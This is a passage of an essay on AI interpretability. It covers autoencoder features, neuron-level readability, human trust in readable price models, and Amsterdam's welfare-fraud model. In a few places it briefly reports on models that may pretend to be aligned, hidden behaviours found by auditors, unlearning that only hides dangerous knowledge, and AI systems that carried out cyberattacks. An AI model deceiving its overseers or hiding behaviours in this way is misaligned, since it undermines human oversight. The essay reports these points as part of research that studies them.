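The features an autoencoder finds depend on the random weights its training starts from. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the features turned up in more than one run. This resembles the XOR network with its thousands of valid explanations, and it means that finding a feature in a single run is weak evidence that the model itself uses it as a unit. Autoencoders trained on networks whose weights are still random can also do well on the usual summary scores, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network learned.

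Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The tests, published in March 2025, included kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. The team compared an ordinary probe with probes that could use only sparse autoencoder features. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used the single best feature couldn't even fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

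Training new autoencoders on chat text closed about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reproductions also did worse than one trained on the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. The loss function gives a reason to expect this, since it penalizes keeping a faint signal equally whether or not the signal is relevant to harm. DeepMind's team then moved its effort elsewhere. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in language models and steering them.

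A good result for an internal method can also mislead, because the model might have given the answer to anyone who asked, in which case looking inside added nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each copy followed a secret rule, a random decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. They trained some copies to state their real rule as the reason for a decision and others to state a false rule that named entirely different facts. The rest got no training in giving reasons.

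A second AI system then had to guess the rule from ten of the copy's decisions and at most one other source of information. Another system applied the guessed rule to the remaining 90 cases, and the score was the share of the copy's decisions it predicted correctly. The rules gave roughly equal numbers of yes and no, so blind guessing would have scored around 50%.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
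|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each of the ten facts pushed the decision one way or the other. It helped in every condition, and it led by about ten points when the guesser saw only three decisions and the copy gave no useful reasons. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. When the copy told the truth about itself, asking it worked best. Every method did poorly on rules that used four facts, with scores between 57% and 61%.

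Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the methods failed. Whether a fact was part of the secret rule explained over half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the autoencoder methods' scores. The autoencoder methods detected, for example, that the input mentioned a car's colour, but not whether colour mattered to the decision. Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to improve on these methods for about 25 hours. It ran 78 experiments and gained only a point or two over relevance patching.

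This result counts against feature-based tools on a forward question, the one they ought to be best at. The test's limits could make the tools look better or worse than they are. The model was small, the rules were artificial, and the autoencoders were ready-made for Gemma rather than trained on the altered copies. Zhong and colleagues reply that a method that fails in such a simple setting will probably not manage a harder one, which seems fair for these versions of the tools. Relevance patching did succeed, but this is only a partial success for mechanistic interpretability. The method needs access to the model's insides, but it only ranks the inputs by influence and does not describe the steps.

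### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two months after DeepMind's results, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that these disappointments were to be expected. They regard a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a mind, and point out that meteorologists don't trace molecules and psychologists don't count neurons. They also argue that any explanation a person can hold in mind must leave things out. Such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, while the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If so short a text could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been much smaller. The explanation will omit the rare cases, where risks often arise.

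In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the researchers had probably found only some of the mechanism.

The argument about length is strong against a complete account of a whole model, and it is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's explanation of why image recognition has no short recipe. It is weaker against an account of one decision. Nobody can hold the code of an operating system in mind, but an engineer can trace a particular crash through it because the crash involves only some of the code. A graph for one prompt is an attempt to do the same with a model. How far the argument applies to one decision then depends on how much of the model one answer uses, which researchers can measure.

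Rare cases are a more serious problem, at least for the limit on errors that Amodei hopes for. That limit would have to hold for inputs nobody thought to examine, and an explanation that is right about the common pattern doesn't limit errors on those inputs.

The comparison with the weather counts only against reading a network weight by weight. Forecasters calculate from physical laws for blocks of air rather than for molecules, and features or neurons might turn out to be blocks of the right size. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons for traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This also means looking inside the model, and it fits DeepMind's finding that a simple probe did best. But a pattern for honesty would not show how a model arrived at a particular answer. Their verdict that the returns from mechanistic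 interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far, given that researchers could change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering the parts that the graph had picked out.

### Back to the neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, helped to write the 2020 work that made superposition plausible. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew much of the evidence in that work in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After looking at the pictures again, Cammarata decided that it was a detector for V shapes. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that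 the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

The essay has stronger evidence than a second look at one neuron. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He repeated this with networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smallest networks, single neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If superposition fully explained hard-to-interpret neurons, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead.

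He suggests that the remaining odd mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related uses during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", since each may do a different job. His preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights.

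A sample of 500 gives the GPT-2 XL figure a margin of error of about four percentage points. The doubt is over what counts as one meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models and standards, and even on GPT-2 XL the second audit had far better tools. Cammarata accepts that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broad a single job may be, and he doesn't consider the exact number very important. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

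A person determined to find one meaning in a set of examples can probably do so for almost any set. A better check is whether the description predicts the neuron's behavior. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested this on the neurons of another Qwen model in the technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A judge given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would make it fire, though distinguishing them from random text is fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the activations that the description implied. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. A good description therefore captures most, but not all, of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated uses.

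*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

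If this holds up, it removes one difficulty with the autoencoders, which is that two of them trained on the same activations can learn different features. A model's neurons are part of the model, so every researcher who examines it will find the same ones.

An account of one answer is much shorter than an account of the whole model, but it is still much too long for one person to read. Tigges and colleagues found that they could set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero with only a 2.9% rise in the model's error, which left the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, there would be 12,800 neuron descriptions to read for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9%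 in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Accounts therefore get longer as models grow, and other AI systems would have to do most of the reading.

Nanda's main objection would stand even if nearly every neuron had a clear description. He worries that describing some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs as well as many larger groups. If 3% of its neurons stayed unexplained, something could go unnoticed in more than 9,000 of them.

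Cammarata answers that understanding one part of a network makes the others easier to understand, as each word filled in on a crossword limits what the others can be. He thinks explaining the whole network may even be easier than isolating one worrying part, such as deception. He also suggests, as a highly speculative idea, that this might be most of what interpretability needs. The crossword comparison seems right for ordinary mechanisms, which involve many neurons and leave traces in many places. It is less reassuring about a rare behaviour that few inputs trigger, because there is less other evidence to constrain an explanation.

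### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, had already announced a turn away from the ambitious goal of fully reverse-engineering models. The team would instead pick problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and would judge its progress by measurable results on them. By that standard, DeepMind's probe is a success whether or not anyone knows how the model came to represent harmful intent.

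Leo Gao replied the same month, defending the ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that a method that only passes today's tests may fail without warning on a different kind of model, and that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is aligned or pretending to be. To make networks easier to understand, he and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, such models are expensive to train for what they can do, and the method does not explain existing models.

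The two programmes differ mostly over what to do while nobody fully understands the models, so they are less opposed than they sound. A company that has to release a model next month needs the probe. But Gao has a point that if nobody knows why each tool works, it is hard to predict when the tools will stop working.

Anthropic's interpretability team, the most prominent group in the ambitious programme, has moved towards the pragmatic one. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main goal had long been to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it had shifted to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the newest models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning will miss more. Another is that AI systems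 have recently done things nobody wanted, including cyberattacks on real targets, and people need to find out why.

Single neurons may serve the pragmatic aims too, though results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them as ready-made detectors of harmful text. These detectors beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. A developer would want to know that before release, and tests of the model's answers could easily miss it.

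### If the forward pass becomes readable

If Cammarata is right, AI systems will soon be able to read a large model neuron by neuron and summarise the result accurately. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a future in which developers turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating, supervise models in use with something like a constant brain scan, and see exactly why a model did something strange.

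If a lender refused an applicant using a model whose neurons could be read, an inspector could see, for example, that a neuron for short employment histories had pushed the answer towards refusal and that the neurons for the applicant's district had played no part. The inspector could also work out what the model would have decided if the employment history had been longer, and whether it treats other applicants in the same way. If a regulator asked which circuit the model used, the lender could no longer choose between two equally good candidates. These may be the most important gains available for detecting hidden aims.

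The inspector would still not know why short employment histories count against people in this model. The cause might be a thousand accurate records of unpaid loans, one badly copied file, or the lender's choice to train on its former staff's decisions instead of on repayments. Any of these could produce the same neuron with the same weights, just as two different sets of past loans gave the small lender the same 5/14.

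Cammarata ran into this limit when he tried to find out how the least legible neurons in InceptionV1 had come to respond to such odd mixtures. He retrained the network and watched those neurons develop, which was possible because the design was public and the network was small enough to train again. An applicant's lawyer who has only the finished model can't retrain it to see how its neurons developed.

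## A price model that people could read in full

Readable models are appealing partly because the person in charge should be able to catch their mistakes. A loan officer who can see how a model arrived at a score, for example, should know better when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Their models were simple weighted sums, not much more complicated than the lender's, that estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side.

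### Two formulas, shown or hidden

The researchers recruited 1,250 participants online for the first experiment and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each one, such as its floor area, monthly maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Four groups also saw a model's predicted price, and the fifth had no model. Two of the four had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two had a model that used all eight facts. For each model, one group also saw its weights and the other did not.

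The researchers built the models so that their prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one. A difference between the groups therefore had to come from what the screen showed about the model, since the advice itself was the same. An earlier version of the paper, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), includes the instructions for participants, which spell out the shorter formula:

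price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet comes to $878,000.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's price (g), saw the price it gave (m), and estimated what the apartment had sold for (e). A smaller |m − g| means the participant simulated the model better, and a smaller |m − e| means they followed it more closely. The last two apartments had odd layouts that made the model's price far too high, so for those a large |m − e| was a good sign.

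On the ten ordinary apartments, the average gaps were as follows:

| What participants saw | Gap between their guess and the model's price | Gap between their estimate and the model's price | Gap between their estimate and the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
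| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the short formula made it much easier to predict the model's output, but the group that saw the long one predicted it less accurately than the groups that saw no formula. Neither formula led people to follow the model more closely, although they would have done better on these apartments by copying its price every time. The four groups with a model priced the apartments about equally well, and far better than the group without one.

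The eleventh apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the models predicted $1.19 million and $1.10 million. Participants with no model came closer to the real price than those with one. Among those with a model, the people who could see the formula did worse than those who couldn't.

The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives

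3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which is $700,000 more than it would give the same apartment with one bathroom. Every group with a model estimated less than this on average, but the groups that saw a formula stayed closer to the model's price. The people who had the reason for the inflated price in front of them corrected it least. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all the prices divided by ten to match the rest of the United States, gave nearly the same results.

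### Why predicting a model is different from catching its errors

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* helps explain how the short formula could succeed on one measure and fail on another. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has a meaning the person can grasp. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will reach a single best solution. Lipton separates these properties from explanations produced after the fact, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases, which may be useful without describing how the model works.

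The two-input formula does well on every kind of transparency. The eight-input formula is harder to simulate. It is also harder to decompose, because it gives a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The negative weight corrects for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms, but a reader could easily take it for a mistake.

None of these properties concerns how far the model's price is from the real one. Simulating the model means calculating m. To notice an error, someone has to judge that m is far from what a buyer would pay, and the formula doesn't contain that information. A participant who correctly calculated $1,516,000 still had to realise that hardly anyone would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a small one-bedroom apartment.

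Lipton's own example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Anyone could see this in a decomposable model. But they would need to know something about hospitals to see that the low risk depended on the extra treatment, and that a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might take that treatment away. Why the model has this weight is a backward question, and answering it requires knowing how the data came about.

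### Was there too much on the screen?

The third experiment complicated the finding. This time 1,000 participants estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

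Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a model's price of $1 million and revises the estimate to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The short visible formula and the long hidden one had about the same influence on participants. Labelling the hidden model's prices as coming from a "human expert" made no difference. This time, participants who saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting the prices of the two odd apartments.

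Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations for the change. The first was information overload, in which people busy with a display of weights may overlook the apartment itself. Estimating every price beforehand would have made them look at each apartment first. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, participants' guesses at the model's price were still on the screen when they made their final estimates. People who knew the short formula had guessed the model's price well, so they saw a number that was far too high. People with a hidden model had wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they saw a lower number.

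The fourth experiment removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step. It had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a red message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula priced the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't see it priced it at $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

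The gap persisted without the guess on the screen, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. The researchers favour overload, which fits the result, but their data don't seem to me to settle the question.

If people missed the errors because they were overwhelmed, eight weights should have been worse than two, but the number of inputs had no clear effect on whether people caught the errors. The warning also asked people to take the odd layout into account, which might have helped whatever the cause. People may instead have missed the errors because a visible sum makes a price look justified. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

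The researchers suggest that designers flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide the model's internals until someone asks for them. Warning people about odd apartments worked, but the researchers knew which ones were odd because they had chosen them. In ordinary use, somebody would have to build a second system to spot the odd cases, and it could miss some.

### Newer studies of AI advice

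Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found evidence both for and against readable models. The best evidence for them comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which used models that first check an input for a few recognisable cues and then compute a verdict from those cues alone. In one of its two studies, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The cues included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the model was wrong about two of the ten emails.

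On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its verdict were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw which cues it had detected were right 68% of the time. This contradicts the apartment result, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Over all ten emails, the two groups scored 81% and 83%, too close to tell apart, while people with no AI scored 76%. From the two studies, which together had 705 participants, Bogani and colleagues conclude that readable models help only when the task seems difficult, the cues are easy to identify and people try out changes to them.

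In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found the opposite effect with a different kind of explanation. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants used it to judge eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

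The group with the most information followed the model's wrong predictions 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. It also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. Nobody worked out the rule in full. The accuracy figure was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% that predicting a pass for every candidate would have scored.

Correll and colleagues did not test a readable model, since a single sentence stating the rule would probably have given the discrimination away. Their result is a warning about explanations that add detail without disclosing how the model decides. Bogani's participants could check what they saw, because a reader can tell from an email whether it puts them under time pressure, but no one can check a weight of $350,000 per bathroom by looking at a particular apartment. This difference may be why one display helped and the other didn't,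 although neither study tested the idea.

Research on language models gives it some support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that showing human fact-checkers only the evidence an AI system had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others.

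However, giving people material they can check may not make their judgments more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and grew more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### How far the apartment results reach

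The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public who received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. They lost nothing by accepting a bad price, and nobody was buying or selling on their advice. An official has more reason to check the output when a public body uses a readable model, as Amsterdam did when it tested one for checking welfare applications. A professional valuer would also probably know how much a third bathroom adds to an apartment's price.

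Expertise may not be enough to catch an AI's mistakes, though. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came with written reasoning and highlighted text, the public made the wrong decision 84% of the time and the tutors 72%.

The experiments also used one kind of small model in one neighbourhood, and each participant spent a single short session with it. The results can't show how people would supervise a large language model using descriptions of its features or neurons. People would probably read another AI system's summary of those descriptions, which the experiments didn't test.

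Readable models can still help people find errors, despite these results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments by looking at the formula, noticing that it put an unreasonable price on extra bathrooms, and working out which layouts it would misprice. They point out that this analysis would have been difficult with a hidden model. They also expect that policy makers may want to see a model used in court to check that it doesn't rely on race or a stand-in for race. Someone checking a model this way can study the weights and look for cases where it fails before anybody uses it, whereas the participants were estimating prices for one apartment after another.

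## Amsterdam's readable model for checking welfare applications

The city of Amsterdam built a readable model, called Smart Check, to help decide which welfare applicants to investigate. It tested the model on real applications, whereas the people in the apartment experiments had nothing at stake. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check with the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries the magazine's story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests behind the story.

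Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because an algorithm the Dutch national government used to look for fraud in child care benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes the doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing its Smart Check model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and be right about more of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

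### Fifteen curves and a threshold

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each input, reads one value off each curve and adds the values up:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are facts about the applicant, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. The second line turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training builds the curves from many very small decision trees, each of which uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve, so the finished model stays readable. Some versions also include joint terms for a few pairs of inputs.

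The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −0.30, the applicant's assets contribute −0.15, three addresses on file add 0.45, an earlier spell on benefits adds 0.10 and the other twelve inputs together add 0.20. The total is 0.30 and the score is 0.57, so the model flags the application. If one address on file contributed −0.05 instead, the same person with one address would score 0.45 and would not be flagged. An applicant who learned this, and whose file listed two old addresses by mistake, would know what to correct.

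Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes the model's inputs on address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them such as postcodes.

Some of these omissions followed objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. The developers then removed variables that might discriminate, but in March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's data in this way was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer, its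 Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

### The first test

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would record a case as "investigation-worthy". The city acknowledged that staff applied this label subjectively.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the results for people with and without Dutch nationality in four ways:

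| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city judged fairness by the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

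The second row shows the opposite disparity, since the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. No adjustment could have made all four rows equal at once, because the model made mistakes and the two groups did not need investigation equally often. The figures imply that staff considered about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. To reduce wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants, the model would have to flag fewer of them. If it dropped the weakest cases first, the remaining flags would be right even more often, and the gap in the second row would widen. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew substantially after the city's correction.

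Those judgements also determine which flags count as "wrong". If staff were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the table understates the bias.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model's and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation of how such a model becomes biased, which is that it copies the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learned from. One possible explanation is that the model learned only from cases that had already gone to an investigator. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. In the records, facts that are common among non-Dutch applicants would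 then have looked like warning signs. Checking this conjecture would require knowing how each of the 3,400 cases came to be investigated.

### Correcting the training data

The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving Western nationals and less to those involving non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation.

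Suppose a hypothetical set of records covers 100 Western nationals, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western nationals, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A common method weights each case by the number of such cases expected if nationality made no difference, here 50, divided by the actual number. Each of the 40 investigation-worthy Western cases then counts 50/40 = 1.25 times, and each of the 60 non-Western ones counts 50/60 = 0.83 times. Weighting the other cases the same way makes half of each group investigation-worthy in the weighted data, which gives the model less basis for treating facts associated with nationality as signs of risk.

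After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking cases that deserved a closer look. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had not checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports later found that the first version was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that the correction made this worse.

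Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He argued that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the corrected model over several months. A flag could now lead to an investigation. One enforcement employee checked whether the flagged case deserved one, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision on the benefit.

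Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more people than the old method and was barely better at finding cases that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation, 7% of real applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. Among the training cases, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Among real applications, those odds are multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.10, or a probability of roughly 9%. This rough calculation shows how a threshold that looks like "more likely than not" could lead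 to investigations of people whose applications were very probably fine. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to have explained it. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because there were so few applications and they were split by group and then into right and wrong flags.

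The city's own account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, which may partly explain the difference. The accounts agree that the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, which was the point that mattered politically.

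Project manager Paul de Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and council members agreed with him on 17 April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Where the facts came from

The curves gave a complete account of how the model scored an application, but people learned most of what went wrong from other sources:

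| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| The model did not use nationality, gender or age | The model |
| How far an applicant's assets or addresses raised the score | The model |
| Over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy | The training records |
| The first version wrongly flagged more migrants | Reinvestigated applications, matched with nationality |
| The correction made things worse for parents | Lighthouse Reports' tests, using data on parenthood |
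| The bias reversed | The pilot |
| Representatives of benefit recipients considered the whole scheme disproportionate | The Participation Council |

Studying the curves could not have revealed the bias against migrants. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags depends on how many people in that group submit sound applications that get high scores. The curves determine the scores, but not which applications are sound or how common high-scoring sound applications are in each group. The corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally in the test but not in the pilot, when different people applied.

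The curves also don't show the correction itself. Someone who plotted them would see the shapes that training produced, but could not tell that the city had given some past cases more weight than others, or that it had done this for nationality but not for parenthood.

The other evidence required unusual cooperation. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and gave the journalists totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust these numbers. The city could not recreate its own split of the records into training and test cases, and some figures for the corrected model differed slightly from those it had published earlier.

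### Predicting cost instead of need

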